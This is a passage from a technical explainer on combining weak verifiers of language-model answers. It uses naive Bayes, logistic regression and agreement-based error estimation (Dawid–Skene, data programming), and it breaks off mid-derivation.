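# Combining weak verifiers of language-model answers with a small labelled set

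## What is weak verification, and why combine several verifiers?

Weak verification is the use of automated checkers that are often wrong to judge a language model's answers. It matters mainly for repeated sampling, in which a developer asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and keeps one of the answers. This can improve results without retraining the model, but the gain depends on which answer the developer keeps. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, can verify a proof written in its own notation because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. Most questions have no such test, but developers have many imperfect checkers and can run several of them on the same answer. They must then decide how far to trust each checker, and a small number of answers already known to be right or wrong can help.

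### Responses, verifiers and scores

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the task as follows. A model gives *K* responses to each of *n* queries. Each response has a label, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not, but the developer knows the labels of very few responses. Each of *m* verifiers scores every response. A selection rule then combines the *m* scores of each response into a single number and returns the response with the highest number for each query. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, scoring 100 responses per problem with 33 verifiers produces 1.65 million scores. The paper's selection rule, Weaver, estimates each verifier's reliability mainly from how often the verifiers agree.

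Most of these verifiers are of two kinds. The first, an LM judge, is a general-purpose language model prompted to classify a response as correct or incorrect. It usually reasons in writing and ends with a yes or a no, which becomes a 1 or a 0. Some developers ask for a grade instead. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on weighting verifiers without labels, had judges grade responses from 0 to 5. Its prompt allowed a 4 or a 5 only after a concrete check had confirmed the final answer.

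A reward model is a language model trained to output a number for the quality of a response, often from examples in which people preferred one response to another. The number need not lie in any fixed range, so 2.5 may be a high score from one reward model and a low score from another. Developers therefore rescale the scores before averaging them, commonly by subtracting the lowest score that the verifier gave to any response to the query and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest scores for that query. If a reward model's scores run from −1 to 4, a score of 2.5 becomes (2.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.7.

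### Two simple rules and a misleading verifier

In an invented example, the correct answer to a query is 12. The model gives five responses, and one judge and two reward models score them, with all scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Response | Final answer | Label | LM judge | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | correct | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
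| B | 15 | incorrect | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| C | 15 | incorrect | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| D | 15 | incorrect | 0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| E | 12 | correct | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.73 |

Majority vote ignores the verifiers and returns the most common final answer, which here is 15 and is wrong. The naive ensemble returns the response with the highest unweighted average score, which here is C and is also wrong. Reward model 2 causes this second error. The other two verifiers average 1.0 for A and 0.65 for C, so without reward model 2 the ensemble would have picked a correct response. Giving reward model 2 any weight below three quarters of the weight on the others would also put A or E on top. We can identify reward model 2 as the bad verifier from the labels, but not from the three columns of scores alone.

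Averaging verifier scores can also fail to help on real questions. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores of seven verifiers on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. This naive ensemble picked a correct response for 51.4% of the questions, while a response drawn at random was correct 52.1% of the time. The difference is about five questions, which suggests that averaging the seven verifiers was no better than picking at random.

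### How much there is to gain

Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, which is 40% for the query in the table. Pass@K is the share of queries with at least one correct response among *K*, which is the upper limit for any selection rule. Selection accuracy is the share of queries for which a rule picks a correct response. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the difference between Pass@K and selection accuracy the generation-verification gap.

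The gap is often wide. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Lee and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had a Pass@1 of 42.3%, a majority-vote accuracy of 49.5% and a Pass@100 of 75.3%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the figures were 28.3%, 32.3% and 95.0%. Part of the smaller model's high Pass@100 is luck, because GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, and a model whose answers vary widely will eventually pick the right one.

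Luck is a less likely explanation when answers are free-form. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that majority-vote accuracy stalled near 43% while the share of problems with at least one correct response (Pass@K) climbed to 98%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains the stall by showing that extra responses keep raising Pass@K, whereas a vote can return only the model's most common answer, so its accuracy settles at the share of problems for which that answer is right.

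Combining verifiers better can close only part of the gap. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) breaks down the shortfall when developers select programs by running model-written tests. Between 4.3 and 7.7 percentage points were lost because the selection rule wasted evidence in the test results. A further 5.4 to 18.6 points were lost because correct and incorrect programs behaved alike on the tests, and no rule that uses only those tests can recover them. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct program even after 500 attempts. Weighting the verifiers addresses the wasted evidence, and adding a verifier of a different kind may help where the existing checks cannot tell responses apart. A better model is needed where the current one never produces a correct response.

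### Measuring one verifier

To count a verifier's mistakes, we first binarise its scores, treating those above a threshold as approval and the rest as rejection. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of correct responses that the verifier approves. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that it approves, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. With a threshold of 0.5, reward model 1 in the table approves both correct responses and one of the three incorrect ones. Reward model 2 approves one of the two correct responses and two of the three incorrect ones.

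Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is 0.83 for reward model 1 and 0.42 for reward model 2, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can make a verifier look better than it is, because it depends on the class balance, the overall share of responses that are correct. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro and gave the right verdict 84% of the time. But GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of those questions, so a verifier that approved every answer would have scored nearly as well on plain accuracy, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

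Some weak verifiers approve too many incorrect responses, while others reject too many correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys verifiers used in training, many of which have a reference answer to compare with. One language-model verifier on MATH-500 approved 33.6% of incorrect responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A reward model, tested on a different set with artificially corrupted responses, approved only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A verifier's error rates can also change with the model that produces the responses, so rates measured on one model's responses may be wrong for another's. For one verifier without a reference answer, the share of incorrect responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing them grew stronger, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work.

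Newer models still have this problem. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

### Why several verifiers can beat one

If three verifiers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the verifiers always made the same mistakes, the majority would be right 70% of the time, and real verifiers fall somewhere in between.

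In practice, verifiers appear to be more reliable when many of them agree. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report in *Weaver*, a plain-language account of their method, that individual verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time on GPQA Diamond. When more than 20 of some 30 verifiers agreed, their joint decision was right 91% of the time. Some of this difference must come from easy questions, on which any verifier does well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a reason to draw the verifiers from different sources: a model that judges its own responses has the same blind spots that produced the errors.

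The evidence is mixed on whether to weight the verifiers. *LLMs as a Jury* found no benefit from weighting each model's vote by its measured accuracy; on GPQA, the weighted vote scored 34.8% and the unweighted vote 35.9%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, using 33 verifiers, found that weighted combinations beat the naive ensemble by up to 11.2 points. However, they derived the weights from the labels of every test response, so this figure shows what weighting could achieve with perfect information, and a developer should expect less. Still, weighting helps most when some verifiers are much worse than others, and the selection accuracy of their verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points.

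### Labels, and three ways of using them

Labels are scarce, and developers use weak verifiers, because there is no cheap and reliable way to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Someone with the right expertise must label the responses, which takes time and money, and even experts make mistakes.

Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the queries, or five to ten queries on the benchmarks in the paper. When a question has a short final answer, an expert only has to solve it once, and a program can then label every response by comparing its answer with the expert's. Lee and colleagues gave the methods that use labels 5% of the queries in each benchmark. On MATH500 that is 2,500 labelled responses, but only 25 problems to solve. For a proof or an essay, someone must read each response.

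Methods differ in the data they learn from. Supervised methods fit their weights using only labelled responses. Unsupervised methods use no labels. They include majority vote, the naive ensemble, and Fully Unsupervised Score Ensembling (FUSE), by Lee and colleagues. Semi-supervised methods, in the strict sense, learn from both labelled and unlabelled responses. Weaver is semi-supervised in this sense because it gets the class balance and thresholds from labels and the error rates from unlabelled scores.

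Researchers use "semi-supervised" more loosely than this. Lee and colleagues describe logistic regression and naive Bayes, two standard statistical methods, as semi-supervised baselines, but their own results tables list both as supervised. The tables are correct, because both methods were fitted to the labelled 5% of queries and then applied to the rest, whose scores had no influence on the weights. If FUSE beats logistic regression, it has therefore beaten a method fitted without 95% of the available scores, which doesn't show that it would beat the best possible use of the labels.

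### Ranking responses and judging them

A developer may want to know which of several responses to a query is best, or whether a particular response is correct. A verifier can be good at one of these judgments and poor at the other.

Reward models are usually trained to rank responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one query changes none of these probabilities, so training does not fix the constant. This does not affect the ranking within a query, but it means that a score of 3 may go with a correct response to one query and an incorrect response to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a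 single reward score needs a further calibration step before it can be read as a probability.

Judging also depends on the share of responses that are correct, in a way that ranking within a query does not. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, Choi and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 0.844 and a false positive rate of 0.402 for GPT-5.5 as a judge. If 60% of responses are correct, about 76% of the responses such a judge approves will be correct. If only 10% are correct, that share drops to about 19%. Iyengar proves that if a system returns a random approved response, its accuracy on a query cannot exceed this share, however many responses it draws.

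Ranking is not always the easier job. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, Iyengar computed how often a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one. The figure was 0.79 with all tasks pooled, but 0.75 when both responses were to the same task. Responses to easier tasks tended to score higher overall, which helps separate correct from incorrect responses across tasks but does not help choose between two attempts at the same task.

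The rescaling in the worked example has a similar effect. It gives each verifier's top response a score of 1, whether that response is correct or only the least bad of five wrong ones. The naive ensemble therefore always returns a response, and its average score cannot be used to detect that all five are wrong.

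## How do logistic regression and naive Bayes learn from a few labels?

With a labelled set, a developer can count each verifier's mistakes and give the better verifiers more weight. Naive Bayes and logistic regression are two standard ways to do this. Naive Bayes estimates how often each verifier approves correct and incorrect responses, then uses those rates to calculate the chance that a new response is correct given the verifiers' verdicts. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels, without estimating error rates. Both methods produce one weight per verifier, but the same labels can lead to quite different weights.

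### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is easiest to follow in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If 40% of responses are correct, the odds that a response is correct are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, before we look at any verdict. Each verdict then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio: the probability of that verdict on a correct response, divided by its probability on an incorrect one. When a verifier approves, this ratio is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. When it rejects, the ratio is (1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate). With *m* verifiers, the rule is:

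odds of being correct = class-balance odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio *m*

A verifier that approves 80% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 4 when it approves and by ¼ when it rejects. A verifier that approves correct and incorrect responses equally often leaves those odds unchanged.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the verifiers are conditionally independent. Among correct responses, one verifier's approval must not change the probability that another approves, and the same must hold among incorrect responses. Without this assumption, we would have to estimate the probability of every combination of verdicts. For *m* verifiers, Saad-Falcon and colleagues count 2^*m* − 1 free parameters for correct responses and as many for incorrect ones. With their 33 verifiers, that is about 8.6 billion for each class, too many to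 estimate from any labelled set. Naive Bayes needs only two error rates per verifier and the class balance, a total of 67 numbers.

### An example with 20 labels

Suppose a developer has labelled 20 responses, 8 correct and 12 incorrect, and three verifiers, A, B and C, have judged all of them. Error rates taken straight from such small counts can be extreme. If C had approved none of the 12 incorrect responses, its false positive rate would be zero and its likelihood ratio infinite. Naive Bayes would then assign a probability of 1 to any response C approved being correct, whatever the other verifiers did.

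Add-one smoothing, also called Laplace smoothing, prevents this by adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary rejection to each set of counts. Verifier A approved 6 of the 8 correct responses, so its smoothed true positive rate is (6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.70.

| Verifier | Correct responses approved | Incorrect responses approved | Smoothed true positive rate | Smoothed false positive rate | Ratio if it approves | Ratio if it rejects |
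|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 7/10 | 6/14 | 1.633 | 0.525 |
| B | 4 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 5/10 | 7/14 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| C | 7 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 8/10 | 2/14 | 5.600 | 0.233 |

Suppose C approves only the first of two new responses to a query, and A and B approve only the second. For the first response, the ratios multiply to 0.525 × 1 × 5.6 = 2.94. Multiplying by the class-balance odds of 8/12 gives odds of 1.96, so the probability of being correct is 1.96 / 2.96, or about 0.66. For the second, the ratios multiply to 1.633 × 1 × 0.233 = 0.381, so the odds are 0.254 and the probability is about 0.20. Counting approvals would pick the second response, two to one, but naive Bayes picks the first.

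Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and shows the weights directly. If we write 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the smoothed rates give:

log-odds = −2.51 + 1.13 × A + 0 × B + 3.18 × C

C's approval has nearly three times the weight of A's, and B's has no weight. The first response wins because C's weight is larger than A's and B's combined.

With so few labels, smoothing noticeably changes the two probabilities, which would otherwise have been 0.75 and 0.14. It makes both less extreme, which seems sensible given how little 20 labels can establish. C approved 7 of 8 correct responses, but a 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. B's interval is about 0.22 to 0.78, so B may be a useful verifier that happened to do badly on these responses.

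### When the class balance cancels

Changing the class balance changes both probabilities in the example but not their order. If only 10% of responses were correct, the class-balance odds would be 1/9 instead of 8/12. The probability for the response that only C approves would fall from 0.66 to 0.25, and the other response's probability would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. The order stays the same because both odds are multiplied by the same class-balance factor.

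The class-balance factor might be large for an easy query and tiny for a hard one, but all responses to the same query share it, so it cancels when we compare those responses. A developer can therefore use naive Bayes to pick the best response without knowing the class balance, but needs a good estimate of it, preferably for queries of similar difficulty, to judge whether that response is correct.

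The likelihood ratios do not cancel this way. If C approves far more incorrect responses on hard queries than on the labelled queries, its weight will be too high and naive Bayes may pick the wrong response.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression starts from the same kind of sum:

log-odds = *b* + *w*₁ × score 1 + *w*₂ × score 2 + … + *w*ₘ × score *m*

Here *b* is a constant, and each *w* is the weight on one verifier's score. The method converts the log-odds *z* into a probability by computing 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). With 33 verifiers, there are 34 numbers to fit, counting the 33 weights and the constant. The constant corresponds to the class balance and also cancels when we rank responses to one query.

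Naive Bayes calculates each verifier's weight from that verifier's counts alone, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Logistic regression starts with initial weights, computes the probability that each labelled response is correct and compares it with the label. If a correct response received too low a probability, the method shifts weight towards the verifiers that scored it highly. It repeats this until no small change to the weights improves the fit.

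Logistic regression and naive Bayes agree exactly when there is a single verifier that only approves or rejects and neither method uses smoothing or a penalty. For example, both give a weight of 4.34 on verifier C's counts alone. With several verifiers, the two methods can differ because only logistic regression accounts for overlap between the verifiers.

Suppose we add two verifiers to the worked example that always return the same verdict as A. Naive Bayes gives each of the three a weight of 1.13, for a total of about 3.40. This is more than C's 3.18, so naive Bayes now selects the response that A approves and C rejects, even though the copies add no information. Logistic regression without a penalty makes the same predictions as before, because only the total weight on the three identical verdicts affects the predictions, and that total can be divided among them in any way.

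Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the scores. Under this assumption, raising a verifier's score from 0.2 to 0.3 changes the log-odds as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, and the effect of one verifier's approval doesn't depend on another verifier's verdict. For approve-or-reject verdicts, the assumption holds whenever the verifiers are conditionally independent, but it can also hold when they are not, so logistic regression assumes less than naive Bayes.

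### The penalty on large weights

Fitting all the weights together is risky when there are few labels. With 33 numerical scores and only 20 labelled responses, some weighted sum will almost always rank every correct response above every incorrect one, even if the scores are pure noise. Logistic regression can then keep improving its fit by making the weights larger, so no finite set of weights fits best.

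The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. Lee and colleagues fitted their logistic regression with the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. These settings add half the sum of the squared weights to the quantity being minimised, so a weight becomes large only if that improves the fit to the labels by enough to outweigh the added penalty.

This penalty has a large effect when the labelled set is small. For verifier C alone, with the 20 labels from the example, it cuts the weight from 4.34 to 1.80. The estimated probability that a response approved by C is correct falls from 0.88 to 0.65. With 2,500 labels in the same proportions, the weight would be 4.27, close to its value without the penalty. Like smoothing in naive Bayes, the penalty prevents overconfident estimates when labels are few and has less effect as labels accumulate.

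The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. A reward model whose scores vary only between 0.4 and 0.5 needs a much larger weight to have the same influence as one whose scores run from 0 to 1, so the penalty reduces its influence more. This is another reason to put the scores on a common scale before fitting.

### Which method needs fewer labels?

Naive Bayes is called generative because it models how the inputs arise for each label. Logistic regression is called discriminative because it models only the label given the inputs. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) showed that naive Bayes can be the better choice when the training set is small. It may approach its best performance with fewer examples, although logistic regression's best performance is higher. Many researchers had preferred discriminative methods almost automatically, arguing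 that one should not solve a harder problem, such as modelling every verifier, on the way to an easier one.

Logistic regression and naive Bayes both decide by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold. Given unlimited examples, logistic regression finds the weights that produce the fewest errors, so naive Bayes cannot do better with weights of the same form. With unlimited examples, naive Bayes does equally well if conditional independence holds, but otherwise it may do worse. Strictly, the proof covers a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of wrong verdicts. Ng and Jordan treat the usual version, which maximises the probability of the labels, as an approximation to it.

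The first half depends on the number of inputs *n*, here the number of verifiers. Logistic regression needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to *n*, because it must find a good combination of weights among all possible combinations. Naive Bayes only has to estimate 2*n* rates and the class balance. The chance that any one rate is badly wrong falls exponentially as the number of examples increases, so the number needed to bring all the rates close to their true values grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Going from 33 verifiers to 330 would multiply the number of examples needed by 10 for logistic regression, but by only about 1.7 for naive Bayes. Because the theory gives only these growth rates, a developer cannot use it to work out whether 20 labels are enough.

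Accurate rates do not guarantee accurate verdicts, because small errors in many rates can add up. Ng and Jordan therefore need further conditions before they can conclude that the error of naive Bayes also settles quickly:

- Neither label may be too rare, and no input may be almost always present or almost always absent for either label.
- A fixed share of the inputs must carry real information about the label, so that the evidence grows as inputs are added.
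- The total log-odds must rarely fall close to zero, where a small error could reverse the verdict. Conditional independence is enough to ensure this when there are many informative inputs, and some weaker conditions also work.

Naive Bayes learns quickly because it treats the inputs separately. An earlier analysis by the statistician Bradley Efron found only a small advantage for a generative method over logistic regression. Ng and Jordan point out that Efron's method also estimated how every pair of inputs varies together, which takes a number of examples at least proportional to the number of inputs. With 33 verifiers, there are 528 such pairs. Extending naive Bayes to handle every pairwise dependence would therefore probably remove much of its advantage on small labelled sets.

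Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 standard datasets, including medical diagnoses and congressional voting records, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of each. Generally, naive Bayes did better with few examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it with more. The exceptions were datasets where logistic regression never caught up, most of them too small to show whether it would have with more examples.

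These experiments may have favoured naive Bayes. Ng and Jordan used add-one smoothing for naive Bayes but did not penalize large weights in logistic regression. When many sets of weights separated the training examples perfectly, they chose among them at random. They acknowledge that a penalty often improves logistic regression in practice. Xue and Titterington report their own experiments and simulations in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* and question whether the two phases appear reliably.

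### What this predicts for verifiers

In theory, naive Bayes should do better than logistic regression when the labelled set is a few dozen unrelated responses. A developer can help it by removing verifiers that approve or reject nearly everything and, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues did with their reward models, those that rank responses no better than chance. It is harder to make the verifiers conditionally independent. On the same collection of verifier scores, Lee and colleagues found large positive and negative correlations between reward models, even among responses with the same label.

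The theory also assumes that the labelled examples are independent of one another, but labelled responses usually come in groups. The 2,500 labelled responses that Lee and colleagues used on MATH500 answer only 25 problems. A verifier may misjudge most of the 100 responses to one problem for the same reason, so these labels provide less information than 2,500 labels on separate problems. They still provide more than 25 labels would, because the responses to each problem contain different mistakes. This makes it hard to tell whether a given labelled set is large enough to be past Ng and Jordan's crossover.

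Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that logistic regression beat naive Bayes even with labels on only 1% of the queries. Its selection accuracy was 70.5% against 67.4% on MATH500, and its lead was wider on GPQA Diamond and MMLU Pro. On MATH500, 1% is only 5 problems, but they come with 500 labelled responses, which may have been enough to fit logistic regression's 34 parameters. Correlations between the verifiers may also have hurt naive Bayes even with this few labels. Ng and Jordan's result is about the share of individual verdicts that are wrong, and a method can give more accurate verdicts but still select worse responses. I think the theory is a good reason to try naive Bayes on a very small labelled set, but not a reason to expect it to beat logistic regression.

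### Numerical scores or yes-or-no verdicts?

The worked example used verifiers that only approve or reject. With reward models, the developer must decide whether to binarise the scores first.

Naive Bayes can use numerical inputs if we assume a shape for their distribution. Ng and Jordan assume that each input follows a bell curve for each label, with different averages but the same spread. A verifier then has more influence when its average scores for correct and incorrect responses are far apart compared with the spread. For 33 verifiers, the method must estimate 66 averages, 33 spreads and the class balance, or 100 numbers in total. It can go wrong if the scores don't follow bell curves. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that some verifiers' scores cluster at both ends of the scale, while others are heavily skewed to one side.

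For naive Bayes, Lee and colleagues binarised each verifier's scores at the median, counting the top half as approvals. This is simple and needs no labels, but it ignores how many responses are correct. On MATH500, 78% of the 70B model's responses were correct. A verifier that approves only half of all responses must therefore reject at least 36% of the correct ones, even if its original scores ranked every correct response above every incorrect one. Naive Bayes can learn this rejection rate and account for it, but it cannot recover the distinctions that the threshold removed. Their logistic regression used the verifiers' original outputs, so any difference in accuracy between the two baselines reflects the inputs as well as the models.

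Saad-Falcon and colleagues isolated the effect of binarisation by fitting logistic regression to both binarised and unbinarised inputs. The table gives selection accuracy. BBH is Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Binarised scores | Numerical scores | Gain from numerical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 93.1% | 97.2% | 4.1 points |
| GPQA | 74.3% | 78.1% | 3.8 points |
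| MMLU College | 87.5% | 90.4% | 2.9 points |
| MMLU Pro | 87.1% | 92.0% | 4.9 points |
| BBH | 90.1% | 96.5% | 6.4 points |

Numerical scores worked better than binarised ones on every benchmark. One likely reason is that binarisation creates ties. Two responses that pass the same thresholds become identical inputs to the model, even if one scored much higher, and selection depends on telling the best response from the next best.

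However, this comparison seems to have used far more labels than a developer would have. The results for MATH500 and MMLU Pro match those that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for logistic regression trained on all 50,000 labelled responses for each benchmark. If so, the model was choosing among responses whose labels it had been trained on. The table is good evidence that binarisation discards useful information, but a model trained on few labels may not be able to use it.

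In a second, more realistic experiment, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained logistic regression on 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the problems in four benchmarks and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with different random choices of training problems. On MATH500, these shares are 5, 25, 50 and 100 problems. Each problem has 100 responses, so the training sets contain 500 to 10,000 labels.

They compared the numerical scores with three ways of binarising them. The first used a threshold of 0.5 for every verifier. The second set each verifier's threshold so that the share of responses it approved matched the true share of correct responses. The third approved only the responses in the top 15% of each verifier's scores.

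Here the advantage of numerical scores largely disappeared. With enough training data, they could separate correct from incorrect responses well across the whole benchmark, but simple thresholds performed about as well and held up better when labels were scarce, especially thresholds that accounted for lopsided scores. Differences in selection accuracy were modest. Approving only the top 15% worked particularly well on GPQA, where correct responses are in the minority, probably because it ignores middling scores and keeps those in which the verifier is most confident.

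Applying a threshold to a numerical score can help even though it throws information away, because the score also carries noise and logistic regression has to treat every step along the scale as equally meaningful. If a reward model is good at separating plausible responses from hopeless ones, but its finer distinctions are arbitrary, a well-placed threshold keeps the useful part. Lee and colleagues similarly note that binarisation can make a verifier's signal more decisive. With thousands of labels spread over many problems, I would give logistic regression the numerical scores. With labels on only a handful of problems, I would also try thresholds and compare the two approaches on labelled problems left out of the fitting.

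## How can agreement between verifiers replace most of the labels?

Naive Bayes uses the rates at which each verifier approves correct and incorrect responses. Measuring these rates directly requires labels, but developers can also estimate them from how often the verifiers agree. If the verifiers make unrelated mistakes, only the correctness of the response can make their verdicts match more often than chance. A verifier that often matches the others is then probably accurate, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the others' is probably uninformative. Statisticians have used this idea since the 1970s, and Weaver uses it to estimate its verifiers' error rates from unlabelled responses.

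### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, in which observers make mistakes and nobody may ever learn the true answer. Their model treats the true answer as a hidden variable and assumes that each observer has their own error rates and that observers are conditionally independent given the true answer. If we replace observers with verifiers and patients with responses, this is the naive Bayes model with the labels missing.

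Dawid and Skene fill in the missing labels with expectation–maximisation (EM), a procedure that starts from a guess about which responses are correct and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current guesses as labels, and count approvals to estimate the class balance and each verifier's error rates.
2. Put those estimates into the naive Bayes formula to get a new probability that each response is correct.

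From the second round on, the guesses are probabilities, so a response with a 0.8 probability of being correct counts as 0.8 of a correct response and 0.2 of an incorrect one. The procedure stops when the estimates barely change from one round to the next.

In an invented example, 40% of responses are correct. Three verifiers each approve 30% of incorrect responses, and they approve 90%, 80% and 70% of correct ones. The developer sees only the verdicts and starts by guessing that a response is correct if at least two verifiers approve it, which happens for 49% of responses. Based on these guesses, the estimated true positive rates are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.75, which puts the verifiers in the right order. The estimated false positive rates are 0.22, 0.19 and 0.18, well below the true 0.30, because the majority vote counts an incorrect response as correct whenever at least two verifiers approve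 it.

Another round moves the estimated class balance only from 49.0% to 48.4%, still far from 40%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, are less confident that it is sure. Each round makes the observed verdicts more probable under the model, but EM can settle on estimates that no small change improves, even when much better ones exist. The result therefore depends on the starting guess, and majority vote can be a poor one.

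Researchers still use the method with language models. *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining the judgments of several models, gives a version for yes-or-no verdicts. It sets each judge's initial accuracy to a random value between 0.5 and 1, so it starts by assuming that every judge beats chance, and it fixes the class balance at one half. *ExeCRE* (2026) applies the method to generated code, with candidate programs as the observers and test inputs as the patients. It reduces each program's outputs to two classes, treats crashes and timeouts as missing data, and turns the estimated error rates into a reliability score for each program.

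### From observers to written rules

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to rules written by programmers. Someone who wants to train a classifier but has no labelled examples writes several short programs, called labelling functions. If the task is to find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease, one function might look up the gene and disease in a database, and another might search for a phrase that suggests causation. Each function votes yes or no, or abstains. Data programming finds the accuracies of the functions that make the observed votes most probable. It then uses these accuracies to combine the votes into a probability for each example, and trains the classifier on the probabilities.

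Ratner and colleagues prove that, under favourable conditions, the error shrinks with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as it normally does with labelled ones. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples in either case, but unlabelled examples are much cheaper. The proof assumes that the two classes are equally common and that each labelling function is right 80% to 90% of the time when it votes, but many weak verifiers are much less accurate than that.

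*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned data programming into a working system. In a user study, subject-matter experts using it built models 2.8 times faster than with seven hours of hand labelling and improved predictive performance by an average of 45.5% over the hand-labelled models. This approach became known as weak supervision.

Verifiers are more like labelling functions than crowd workers, because a developer has a few dozen verifiers that each score every response, while a crowdsourcing project has many workers who each label a few items. But a programmer can rewrite a labelling function that performs badly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that verifiers are finished models that a developer cannot easily adjust, and that their accuracy varies widely. Weaver therefore has to discard some verifiers before it can use agreement to weight the rest.

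### What agreement between two verifiers reveals

Two verifiers can agree often even if neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. If each approves 90% of responses at random, both approve 81% of the time and both reject 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of responses. We therefore need to subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Let *p* be the class balance, and let verifier *i* have true positive rate *t*ᵢ and false positive rate *f*ᵢ. The difference *d*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ measures how well the verifier separates correct from incorrect responses. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that approves both kinds equally often, and negative for one that is worse than chance. (It also equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1.) The verifier's overall approval rate, which the developer can observe, is:

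*a*ᵢ = *p* *t*ᵢ + (1 − *p*) *f*ᵢ

If verifiers 1 and 2 are conditionally independent, they both approve a correct response with probability *t*₁*t*₂ and an incorrect one with probability *f*₁*f*₂. The share of all responses that both approve is therefore:

*p* *t*₁*t*₂ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁*f*₂

If their verdicts had no relation at all, this share would be *a*₁*a*₂. The covariance is the actual share minus *a*₁*a*₂. When we multiply out *a*₁*a*₂, we get:

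*p*² *t*₁*t*₂ + *p*(1 − *p*)(*t*₁*f*₂ + *f*₁*t*₂) + (1 − *p*)² *f*₁*f*₂

Subtracting this leaves *p* − *p*² copies of *t*₁*t*₂ and (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)² copies of *f*₁*f*₂. Both of these factors equal *p*(1 − *p*), so:

covariance = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t*₁*t*₂ − *t*₁*f*₂ − *f*₁*t*₂ + *f*₁*f*₂) = *p*(1 − *p*) *d*₁*d*₂

Parisi and colleagues prove the same identity for verdicts coded as +1 and −1, a coding that makes every covariance four times as large. The developer can compute the left side of the identity from unlabelled verdicts, while the right side contains the quantities that would normally require labels.

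The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when half of the responses are correct and falls towards zero when nearly all are correct or nearly all are wrong. At either extreme, agreement carries little information because correctness varies too little between responses to make the verdicts vary together.

### How three verifiers determine the error rates

One covariance gives only the product of two unknowns. With a third verifier there are three covariances and three unknown differences, and we can isolate any one of them:

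cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = *p*(1 − *p*) *d*₁²

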